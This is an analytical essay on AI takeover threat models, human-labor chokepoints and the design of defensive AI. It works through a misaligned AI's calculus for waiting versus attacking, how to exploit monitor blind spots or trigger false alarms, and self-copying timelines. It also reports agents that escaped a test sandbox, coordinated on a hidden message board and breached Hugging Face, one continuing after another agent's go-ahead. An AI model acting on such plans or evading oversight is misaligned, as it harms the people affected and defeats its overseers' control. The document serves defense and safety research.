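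The argument is stronger for electricity than for chips. A million copies of an efficient model need only about 0.1 percent of the chips now running, so an AI alone with the world's hardware would have hundreds of spares for every chip in use. It couldn't grow for long that way, but it could survive for many years if it had power. Those copies would draw about 29 MW, roughly as much as the data center in the earlier example. One modest power plant and enough robots to maintain it might be enough, which would be much easier to achieve than replacing tens of millions of workers.

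Vermeer, who led a RAND study of extinction risk in 2025, makes independence from people one of four requirements in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* To wipe out humanity, an AI would have to

- adopt that objective
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough
- carry on without people to support it.

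The study considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and runaway global warming. In each case some people would probably survive the initial disaster, so the AI would have to keep acting after society began to collapse. An AI that lacked any of the four capabilities would fail to wipe out humanity. It could still cause considerable devastation, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

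Both arguments are about extinction, but an AI can take power without killing anyone. In January 2026 Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, called it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical jobs. Power plant workers keep working under most governments because they need their wages and their families need electricity. AI's dependence on human labor protects people only if they would stop working, and an AI in power would try to make sure they had no reason to stop or were too frightened to.

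### How soon AI could do without them

Planned Obsolescence defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, along with its chips, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036. The forecast assumes that AI companies and their suppliers will automate their work as soon as they can, and that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will delay them by no more than a couple of years.

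Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. He bases this on the slow progress of simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small delivery robots were carrying lunches along the sidewalks. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough, yet they are still not everywhere. Lee expects getting from a working humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots to take another 10 to 20 years.

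Cotra and Lee disagree most about why humanoid robots aren't useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is the robots' brains, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, with clumsy hands, batteries that run down in an hour or two and joints that wear out.

Factories limit the pace as well. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Existing suppliers of precision gears could support about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Their estimate leaves out robots that build robots and assumes that human managers run the expansion. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a superintelligent AI runs it, and production reaches a million robots a month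 by the end of 2028.

Suppose 30 million people sustain AI, and a robot can do any of their jobs for 12 hours a day and spends the rest charging or being repaired. Each robot then works 84 hours a week, about as much as two people, so replacing everyone would take about 14 million robots. Factories making 10 million a year would supply them in about a year and a half. At 3 million a year, it would take nearly five years. But if each robot wore out after two years, factories making 3 million a year could never keep more than 6 million working, which is why Lee stresses repairs.

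Once robots can make robots, growth could be much faster. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the research organization Forethought discuss a case for doubling every week, and the limits on natural resources that might prevent it. Output grows about a thousandfold in ten doublings, which would take ten years at the first rate and ten weeks at the second. Davidson and MacAskill expect AI to start by directing human workers, and only later to run machines that reproduce without them. During the first stage, workers can still refuse the AI's instructions.

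AI may take over desk work much sooner. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they raised that to 75 percent in July. But by November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

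If such an AI arrives at the end of 2027 and Cotra's ten-year forecast is right, it would outperform the best human experts for about eight years while still needing people. In Cotra's faster case, this gap is about three years. Chokepoints matter most during the gap. It could be shorter, because Cotra made the forecast ten months before Lifland and colleagues' update, and faster software progress should also bring better robots sooner.

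### Robots and clerks

A misaligned AI may be able to hijack existing robots instead of building its own. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an enemy's control. In their example, hijacked drones and vehicles carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while self-driving cars block the highways. There might then be too few people to make repairs, because robots had taken over their work. That shortage would also make it harder to fall back on manual operation, which saved Ukraine's power companies.

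Today's robots could do a lot of harm but couldn't keep a power plant running. According to Denain and Rivière, factories made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. Hijacked drones might help an AI win a fight, but it would still need people to repair power plants afterward.

Human approvals at banks and suppliers could disappear before human physical work does, since replacing a clerk takes only software. When a bank calls a customer to confirm a payment, the call protects the account because a person answers. If the bank's AI agent makes the call and the customer's AI assistant answers it, no person checks the payment. Four independent approvers may also be replaced by four copies of the same model, whose approvals would not be independent.

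This can happen without any AI planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and that this pressure fades as AI takes over the work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined how a few human leaders could use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed willing soldiers and officials, but AI systems that replace them could be built to obey. Soldiers who might refuse orders are a chokepoint, and removing them would also help a misaligned AI.

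In *AI 2027*, commanders in both the United States and China agree to take people out of the loop because their AIs warn them about the other side's weapons. Agent-5 still has to ask permission for high-level decisions, but officials almost always follow its recommendations. An auditor who only checked for a person's signature would find nothing wrong, so it would be better to check how often the person refuses.

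### Why waiting is risky for the AI

The weakest part of the objection is its claim that the AI loses little by waiting. While the AI waits, its developer may discover its real goals, retrain it, or replace it with a model that has different goals.

Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of success if it attacks now, and a 90 percent chance after ten years of automation. Each year of waiting carries a risk *h* that people catch it or replace it. (These numbers are invented.) Waiting gives the AI a better chance when

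0.9 × (1 − *h*)^10 > 0.05,

or when *h* is below about 25 percent.

| Chance of success now | Years until automation is complete | Waiting is better if the yearly risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 10% |
| 5% | 10 | 25% |
| 1% | 10 | 36% |
| 5% | 5 | 44% |

Stronger chokepoints make an AI more willing to wait, because they reduce what it can gain by attacking now. Faster automation does the same by shortening the wait. Better detection and more frequent retraining make it less willing to wait, and may lead it to attack early, while its chances are still poor.

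Developers replace their leading models within about a year, which seems to put a model's yearly risk of replacement far above 25 percent. But a new model trained in much the same way may inherit the old one's goals, in which case the old one loses little by being replaced. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 secretly works to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4. An AI that isn't confident it can do this must choose between acting now, when it would probably fail, and waiting, when it would probably be replaced.

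Replacing models frequently also creates a risk for the defenders, because every new misaligned model gets a chance to attack. If ten models in a row each attack with a 5 percent chance of success, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent.

An AI that waits must also lie consistently for years. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and the company locks the memory bank through which half a million copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. Researchers then isolate saved versions of the model from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies can't coordinate and tell contradictory lies, so the company shuts Agent-4 down. This is fiction, so it can't show how well the method would work, but real developers also keep saved versions and could try it.

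Other AIs complicate the plan too. A misaligned model at a rival company might attack first and alert people to the danger, or seize the resources the patient AI was counting on. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems avoid this by secretly making a deal.

A misaligned AI may not wait. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 acted at once, in pursuit of the tasks they had been given. A patient AI also has to care about the distant future, and AI Impacts notes that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power. Some misaligned systems will therefore probably reveal themselves early, but these are likely to be the less dangerous ones.

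### What people do with the time

If a misaligned AI waits eight years because of chokepoints, researchers can use that time to discover its goals. They can develop ways to read a model's internal computations, test whether retraining changes its goals or only its behavior, and build successors they have better reason to trust. The AI can do much of this work, as long as people or other systems can check the results.

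If nobody does the research, the delay helps only the AI, because its robots multiply while people get used to relying on it. In the bleak ending of *AI 2027*, people trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery, and they joke about those who still worry. That trust is a mistake, because a year of perfect behavior rules out only an impatient misaligned AI. A patient one would behave as perfectly that year as a well-meaning AI would.

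People also need to know how much time is left. Cotra proposes mapping everything that goes into producing AI and tracking each year how many people are still essential. An AI might not need to wait until that number reaches zero. Cotra thinks that with the right robots, it could fall to thousands, whom an AI could direct through cameras and earpieces. At that point the AI might get by with a small group of people whom it had bribed, threatened or won over. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, because the remaining jobs are spread all over the world. If he is right, the AI would need cooperation from too many people to keep its plans secret.

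Such a count could have a fixed limit, like the ones developers set for alarms. For example, governments could agree that when fewer than a million people are essential, no company may automate further until outside experts have examined its leading models. Without an agreed number, companies will always have a good commercial reason to automate one more plant.

### Keeping some chokepoints on purpose

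A law that requires a human operator doesn't create a chokepoint if a robot could do the job just as well. When the AI attacks, it will break the law and use the robot. Human labor remains a barrier only while the AI lacks machines that can replace human workers, so the most useful restrictions are those on robots.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Robots could accept software updates only through a cable at an authorized charging station, and could have too little computing power on board to run a large model. Designers could leave out any arm, sensor or motor strength that the task doesn't require, since a hacked vacuum cleaner is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid. Governments could ban the riskiest combinations of mobility, dexterity and onboard AI in sensitive places. An AI that controlled the manufacturer's servers could still send a hostile update through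 the cable, so manufacturers should also install each update on a few robots and wait before sending it to the rest.

These restrictions have an economic cost, because a robot that can do many jobs is both more valuable and more dangerous than one that can do a single job. Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, broad restrictions that wouldn't sacrifice some economic benefit. Lee, however, thinks specialized robots will usually be cheaper and more durable than humanoids, with a person nearby to carry parts and make repairs. If so, the safer arrangement will also be the profitable one for a while, and governments would only have to preserve it.

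Governments could afford to keep trained people in reserve. Paying 100,000 technicians $150,000 a year each to stay able to run power plants, substations and chip factories by hand would cost $15 billion a year. That is about the price of 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, which is 1 percent of the stock now running. The technicians would let people shut off automated plants without losing their own electricity, which would make a shutdown much easier to order, but they wouldn't stop a self-sufficient AI from running its own plants.

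Competition is a harder problem than cost. A chip factory that keeps people on the night shift may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that limits its robots may fall behind its rivals. If two economies start equal and one doubles every year while the other doubles every two years, the first is 32 times as large after a decade. Even lengthening the doubling time from 12 months to 13 leaves an economy about 40 percent smaller after ten years. Governments should therefore prefer safeguards with a fixed cost, such as hand-operated breakers or a paid reserve of technicians, to rules that slow growth itself. Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in this kind of expansion, and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. A government that takes those possibilities seriously will not limit its robots unless other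 countries do the same.

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the US government in the scenario realizes that it has no control over events while the race continues, and the plan depends on joint regulation with China. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the agreement as an arms control deal that still advances research on aligning and controlling AI during the extra years.

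The plan also deliberately creates a chokepoint. The AI Futures Project, which published it, calls this "mutually assured compute destruction": each side leaves its AI hardware exposed to destruction by the other. This is frightening, since a false alarm could wreck much of the world's computing, but it doesn't depend on anyone refusing to buy robots. Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year even with the slowdown. At that pace, human labor would probably stop being a chokepoint well before 2040, and the defense would have to rely mostly on the exposed hardware.

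## Fast attacks and the authority given to defensive AI

A misaligned AI doesn't have to wait for robots if its attack happens entirely on computers. Other attacks have slow steps but finish them while everything still looks legitimate, so almost no delay is left when the first alarm goes off. People can't respond quickly enough to either kind, which is the best reason to let a defensive AI act without human approval.

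### Attacks that are over in minutes

Destroying data is the simplest example of a fast attack. An AI with administrator rights on a thousand computers can erase all of them almost as quickly as one. People can't interrupt that, but they can limit the damage by keeping backups on unplugged drives in a locked room.

Extortion can be just as fast. Once an AI has copied a hospital's patient records, it can threaten to publish them. If it demands money, a bank still has to release the payment. But it could demand that an official put off a shutdown for a day, which involves no bank or supplier. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a scenario in which an AI kills 1 percent of the world's population to show its power and then scares everyone else into submission. The killing might well involve slow steps, but the AI could then threaten the survivors without any.

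An AI can also copy itself to many small computers. Suppose a small model takes up 20 gigabytes and already has a way into ordinary home computers. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, one copy takes about 27 minutes. If the number of copies doubles each time, one becomes about a million after 20 rounds, or about nine hours. A model that needs a rack of chips can't spread this way. One that fits on a laptop is less capable, but a million copies of it would be very hard to remove.

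Some attacks use access that people granted for good reasons. For example, an AI might order a hospital's medicines for two years, then cancel every order in one night. Earning the hospital's trust would be a slow step, but nobody would have a reason to interrupt it.

An AI that has gained control of a power company's breakers could threaten to open them if anyone cut the power to its own data centers. The attackers in Ukraine spent more than six months inside the networks before they opened any breakers, but an AI making this threat would already have finished that work. The threat is weaker if enough crews can close the breakers by hand.

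Recruited people pose a different problem, because the slow step remains but is harder to notice. Suppose an AI hires 20 technicians to install equipment and tells them that the client is an ordinary company. The installation takes just as long, but a guard who sees a technician with a work order has no reason to raise an alarm. The technicians may become suspicious, however. If each has a 5 percent chance of reporting the job, independently of the others, the chance that nobody reports it is about 36 percent. With 50 technicians, that chance falls to about 8 percent, so an AI has good reason to use as few people as it can.

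### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without needing any deliveries or anyone's consent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They got online, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and attacked Hugging Face to look for help with the test. By Saturday, July 11, they were running commands on its servers, and by Sunday they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. OpenAI's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization.

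OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, eight days after the agents got in. Staff began stopping the test runs that day and linked them to the breach on July 20.

People had little chance of following the attack over that weekend, but they had weeks beforehand to prevent it. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, and an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the security team made repairs that incidentally wiped the message board. The team didn't realize what the board was for, and by July 8 the agents had built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

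OpenAI also had AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on this test. It later found that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been ample time, since OpenAI can stop a run in two and a half hours. The breach therefore supports using existing monitors at least as strongly as it supports giving defensive AI more power.

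The other case is a test result from December. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network designed to be secure, with no deliberate way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models then attacked it without human help.

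| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The lack of a security team matters most here, and the disabled safeguards matter less because a misaligned AI that had copied itself to other hardware might well be running without them.

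Fifteen hours is fast for breaking into a well-protected network, but not instantaneous. At the detection rate in the earlier worked example, 0.2 per day, defenders would notice a run of median length before it finished only 12 percent of the time. If they need two and a half hours to respond and want to stop 99 percent of such runs, they must detect intruders within 2.8 hours on average. For the fastest run, the average would have to be a little over half an hour. These targets are demanding, but AI that only watches and raises alarms might meet them, and people could still decide how to respond.

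### Four ways to share the decision

Defenders can divide the work between people and machines in four ways:

1. **A person decides.** Software may gather the evidence, but nothing happens until someone gives the order.
2. **A fixed automatic trip acts.** A simple device or rule stops a process when a reading crosses a set limit, without any AI judgment.
3. **An AI may only stop or isolate.** It judges for itself when to do so, but it can't delete or change anything, and only a person can restart what it has stopped.
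4. **An AI may act freely.** It chooses its own methods, which could include entering other people's computers and deleting what it finds there.

The right choice depends on how much time there is and what a wrong action would cost.

| Defensive task | Time available | Cost of a wrong action | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power to a data center | Hours to days | High, since other users lose service | A person decides |
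| Holding a suspicious order for DNA | Days | Low, since the customer can wait | A person decides |
| Closing a network link that exceeds its data limit | Seconds | Moderate, since legitimate transfers stop too | A fixed automatic trip acts |
| Freezing one agent's account | Seconds | Low, since one job stops | An AI may only stop or isolate |
| Removing an AI from thousands of strangers' computers | Minutes to hours | Very high and hard to reverse | An AI may act freely, if anyone does this at all |

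Deciding how much authority to give a defensive AI is hardest when there is little time to act and a mistake would do serious harm. Defenders can often split the response so that the urgent step would do little harm if it turned out to be a mistake. If an AI seems to be attacking a hospital, a defensive AI could disconnect the hospital from the internet for ten minutes while the hospital's own machines keep running. A person could use that time to decide whether to do anything more drastic.

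Commercial products already make some of these distinctions. Axios reports that Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. A company might let an AI halt a session on its own but require a person to decide whether to halt the whole account.

A defensive AI that is only allowed to shut things down can still do great harm. If it may stop any pump in a water system, it can cut off a city's water. Small shutdowns also add up, so the AI's authority needs a limit. Suppose it may isolate 1 percent of a company's computers per hour without approval. If it malfunctions at midnight, it could isolate 8 percent of them by 8 a.m. But an attack that spreads to 5 percent of the computers per hour will outrun it, and the night staff will have to wake someone to approve a faster response.

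### Relays and trading halts

Fixed automatic trips are much older than AI. A protective relay measures the current in a power line and opens a breaker when the current is too high. If a tree falls on the line, the current can jump to many times its normal level, and the relay and breaker typically cut it off in about a tenth of a second, faster than a person could react. Engineers can give the relay this authority without worrying about misalignment, because all it can do is open its breaker.

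A relay can still cause a disaster if its limit is wrong. On November 9, 1965, a relay at a power station near Niagara Falls disconnected a healthy line because the power flowing through it had risen above a limit that engineers had set too low. The load shifted to four parallel lines, which then disconnected too, and the failure spread until about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States lost power. Similarly, when the data centers disconnected from the grid in July 2026, each building's equipment protected that building at the expense of the grid.

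Stock markets use automatic halts to give people time to think. Trading in the United States stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent it stops for the day. Exchanges halted trading under the 7 percent rule on four days in March 2020.

China introduced a stricter version in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause at 5 percent and an early close at 7 percent. Investors who feared being unable to sell rushed to sell before prices hit the limit, which pushed prices toward it. On January 7, trading ended for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night, after only four trading days.

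A misaligned AI that knows about a trip might also try to act before it triggers. If it expects a link to close after 100 gigabytes, it will send the most useful data first. Defenders should therefore set the limit low enough that whatever gets through before the trip does only tolerable harm. They also have to protect the limit from tampering, because many modern relays are small computers, and an AI that can reprogram one can raise its limit or make it trip at will.

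OpenAI's Control Room also halts the output of research models if it fails, so an AI can't escape by crashing it. But an attacker could disrupt the company's research just by crashing the Control Room.

### When an automatic stop is worthwhile

Whoever sets up an automatic stop has to weigh the same costs as the official in the earlier shutdown example, but in advance. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real and *C* the cost of a false stop. Let *H* be the harm that a stop averts when the attack is real, after subtracting the cost of the stop. On average, stopping gains *pH* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is the better choice when

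*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If a false stop costs $1 billion and a real one averts $100 billion in harm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

The harm averted, *H*, depends on whether the stop works. If the AI has probably already copied itself elsewhere, so that a stop has only a one in five chance of preventing the harm, *H* falls to about $20 billion and the threshold rises to nearly 5 percent.

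An automatic device can't observe *p* directly. It receives an alarm, and the chance that the alarm is real depends on how often false ones occur. Suppose a real attack begins on one day in 10,000 and the detector catches half of them. If it also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, the chance that an alarm is real is 4.8 percent, and stopping is worthwhile. If it gives a false alarm on one day in 100, that chance is only 0.5 percent, and the device should not act on the alarm. Stopping breaks even when false alarms occur about once every 200 days.

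A misaligned AI can exploit this by causing false alarms on purpose. It only has to make the chance of an attack seem higher than 1 percent. One false stop a week would cost $52 billion a year. The AI can also hide a real attack among the false ones.

| False alarms per real attack | Chance that an alarm is real | Loss if defenders stop every time | Loss if they never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | $20 billion | $100 billion |
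| 100 | 1% | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 200 | 0.5% | $200 billion | $100 billion |

With 100 or more false alarms for every real attack, defenders lose at least $100 billion whatever they do. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because defenders then ignore the real attack along with the false alarms.

The best remedy is to make each stop cheaper. If defenders isolate one cluster of computers for an hour instead of shutting down a whole service, a false stop might cost $10 million. It would then take 10,000 false alarms to do as much damage as one real attack. Defenders can also require two different signals before a stop, such as unusual network traffic and an unexpected rise on a power meter that the AI can't reach. They will miss some real attacks this way, but two signals are much harder to fake than one.

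False alarms are risky for the AI as well. If each one has a 5 percent chance of leading investigators to the source, an AI that sets off 100 has about a 0.6 percent chance of staying hidden. The risk is this high only if people investigate every false alarm as seriously as a real one, which they probably won't do after the thirtieth.

### Whether only a superintelligence can stop another

Many arguments for powerful defensive AI rest on the claim that only a superintelligent agent can stop another. If this is true, people have to delegate defense to AI. Delegation would also be extremely dangerous, because any group of agents strong enough to stop a takeover would be strong enough to carry one out together.

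Carlsmith accepts part of the argument in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. A very capable AI might use strategies that people couldn't anticipate or couldn't recognize as they unfolded. Reliably blocking such strategies would probably take superhuman help, both to find vulnerabilities in advance and to notice an attack in progress. But people might get that help from a combination of narrower or weaker AI systems, including ones with little ability to pursue goals of their own, rather than from another agent of the same kind.

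Carlsmith likens active defenses, which watch and respond, to a prison's guards, and fixed defenses to its bars. The RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater mostly trust fixed defenses. A one-time pad is unbreakable however intelligent the attacker is, and even a superintelligence can't send data through a cable that isn't there. These examples show that not every defense has to match its attacker's intelligence.

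They don't entirely refute the stronger claim, though, because a defender has to block every route of attack. Vermeer and Heitzenrater are right that particular barriers can hold, and Carlsmith is right that people may not know which barriers are missing. For example, an unplugged cable remains a barrier without any intelligence to maintain it, but it may take a great deal of intelligence to notice that there is a second cable.

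That favors using defensive AI to inspect systems before an attack. It could search a power plant's designs for forgotten connections and give the engineers a list. The engineers would check each connection and unplug any that should be removed, so the AI would need no control over the plant. The AI could still deliberately leave a connection off the list.

Engineers can test an AI inspector by planting faults and seeing whether it reports them, a method adapted from one Carlsmith discusses for AI that checks other AI. An inspector that reports only 12 of 20 planted faults is careless or dishonest, but one that reports all 20 may have recognized which faults were planted and kept quiet about a real one. Carlsmith considers it "extremely dicey" to have a superintelligence overseen by AI that people don't already trust, because the two could cooperate in ways no human would notice.

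The claim is weakest for AI between human-level and moderately superhuman. If people can detect all of such an AI's strategies in time, they don't need superhuman help to recognize them. But Carlsmith warns that an AI's abilities will probably be uneven. A model might be far better than any human at breaking into networks but still mediocre at running a business. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that defenders already need AI help with networks, but those results don't show whether people need it to guard a loading dock.

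An imperfect defense has some value even against a true superintelligence, because an AI that might fail has less reason to attack than one that is certain to win. Each added barrier could change whether the AI attacks.

### Hunters and automatic shutdowns

The case for letting a defensive AI act freely is strongest when a misaligned AI has already spread to computers worldwide. Vermeer considers two kinds of defensive AI for this situation. Digital vermin would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing time that the misaligned AI needs. Hunter/killer AI would break into infected computers and delete the misaligned AI.

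A hunter AI would have to be good at breaking into computers, able to defeat an adaptable opponent, and still under human control or reliably on people's side. Vermeer suspects the last two requirements may conflict. A hunter that people restrict may lose to an opponent without restrictions, but if they leave it unrestricted, it may become a second threat.

The hunter might have much more computing power than the misaligned AI. People could give the hunter entire data centers, while the misaligned AI would be scavenging for computing power on scattered devices and fighting their defenses. If more computing power makes an AI more capable, the hunter might win despite its restrictions. This advantage would be much smaller if the misaligned AI had also taken over data centers.

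The Hugging Face breach suggests that hunting could also go wrong if the misaligned AI wins over the hunter. The agents in the breach often adopted goals from one another. One stopped because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission and carried on. A hunter would have to read its opponent's files and messages, which might influence it in the same way. The hunter could also influence its opponent. Some agents refused to take part in the breach, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, so a misaligned AI may not be able to count on all its copies.

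People would also have to get rid of the hunters afterward. Vermeer suggests building a kill switch into digital vermin, but notes that the misaligned AI could find and use it. Vermeer also describes a layered response in which AI tools attack first and governments then shut down the internet. After the shutdown, people could no longer order the tools to stop. Each copy could instead have an expiry date, as licensed chips do, but a program that can rewrite itself to survive could also remove the date.

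Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than electromagnetic pulses or a global internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. This is a weak endorsement because the alternatives do so badly. Researchers should study hunters in sealed environments, but keeping one ready for automatic release would be reckless, because a hunter released by mistake could do the kind of damage it was meant to prevent.

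OpenAI has a much more limited aim. Its monitoring will have several levels of response, eventually including "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If this means stopping research jobs on the company's own computers, it is a sensible use of AI that is only allowed to stop or isolate. OpenAI loses some research time if a stop is mistaken, and the 2026 incidents show how much harm a justified stop can prevent. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can approve restarting a run. That approval should always come from a person, since an AI that can both stop and restart jobs can decide which research goes ahead.

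The same power would be harder to justify over a model that hospitals use, because a false stop would do far more harm and an attacker would gain more by causing one. OpenAI says that safeguards need to operate at the speed of the agents themselves. This is true of pausing a job, but it doesn't mean an AI should also decide how to clean up, whom to blame or what else to switch off. People usually have time for those decisions once the job has stopped.

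### The authority of AI that only detects

A defensive AI that can only raise alarms still has a lot of authority in practice, because people act on what it reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the monitoring behind OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Software monitors a model's internal state and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page the staff. Under the rule, a page is effectively a stop order that a person has half an hour to cancel.

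OpenAI should count this as limited delegation. If staff cancel one stop in 50, the AI is effectively deciding the other 49. Its authority is tolerable because it can only pause research.

A detector has even more power when it raises no alarm, because people rarely examine what it hasn't flagged. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its AI monitor on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. If it had had a 50 percent chance of catching each attack on each trial, it would have missed all ten trials of an attack only about once in a thousand. It evidently had blind spots, so running the same monitor again would help little. The evaluation group METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities. An AI that learns where the blind spots are can keep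 exploiting them without being flagged.

Random checks by people reduce this power. Suppose staff review 1 percent of the acts that the monitor passes. If an attack takes 300 acts, they have a 95 percent chance of reviewing at least one. If it takes only five, the chance is about 5 percent. The reviewer also has to recognize the act as part of an attack, which may be impossible when it looks like routine maintenance. A different kind of detector, such as a power meter or a limit on outgoing data, can catch some of what both the monitor and the reviewer miss.

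AI also influences people when it explains what happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI helped detect the July breach and that AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents worked out the sequence of events, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. At one minute per event, a person would have needed about seven working weeks just to read the log. Hugging Face therefore had little choice but to rely on the AI's account when deciding what to repair.

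If such an account were wrong, people could follow every approval procedure and still serve a misaligned AI's goals. In the RAND exercise, officials' choices depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. An analysis system compromised by the rogue AI could lead them to blame the wrong party, even if it had no power to give orders. Investigators should therefore keep the original logs where no AI can change them, and check by hand the few entries on which a major decision depends. If ten of 17,000 entries implicate China, for example, an official can ask to see those ten.

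The company that supplies the AI also has some authority. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials from being sent outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to test and prepare such a model before they need it. Defenders have an even stronger reason to prepare an alternative if the misaligned AI is itself one of the leading commercial models.
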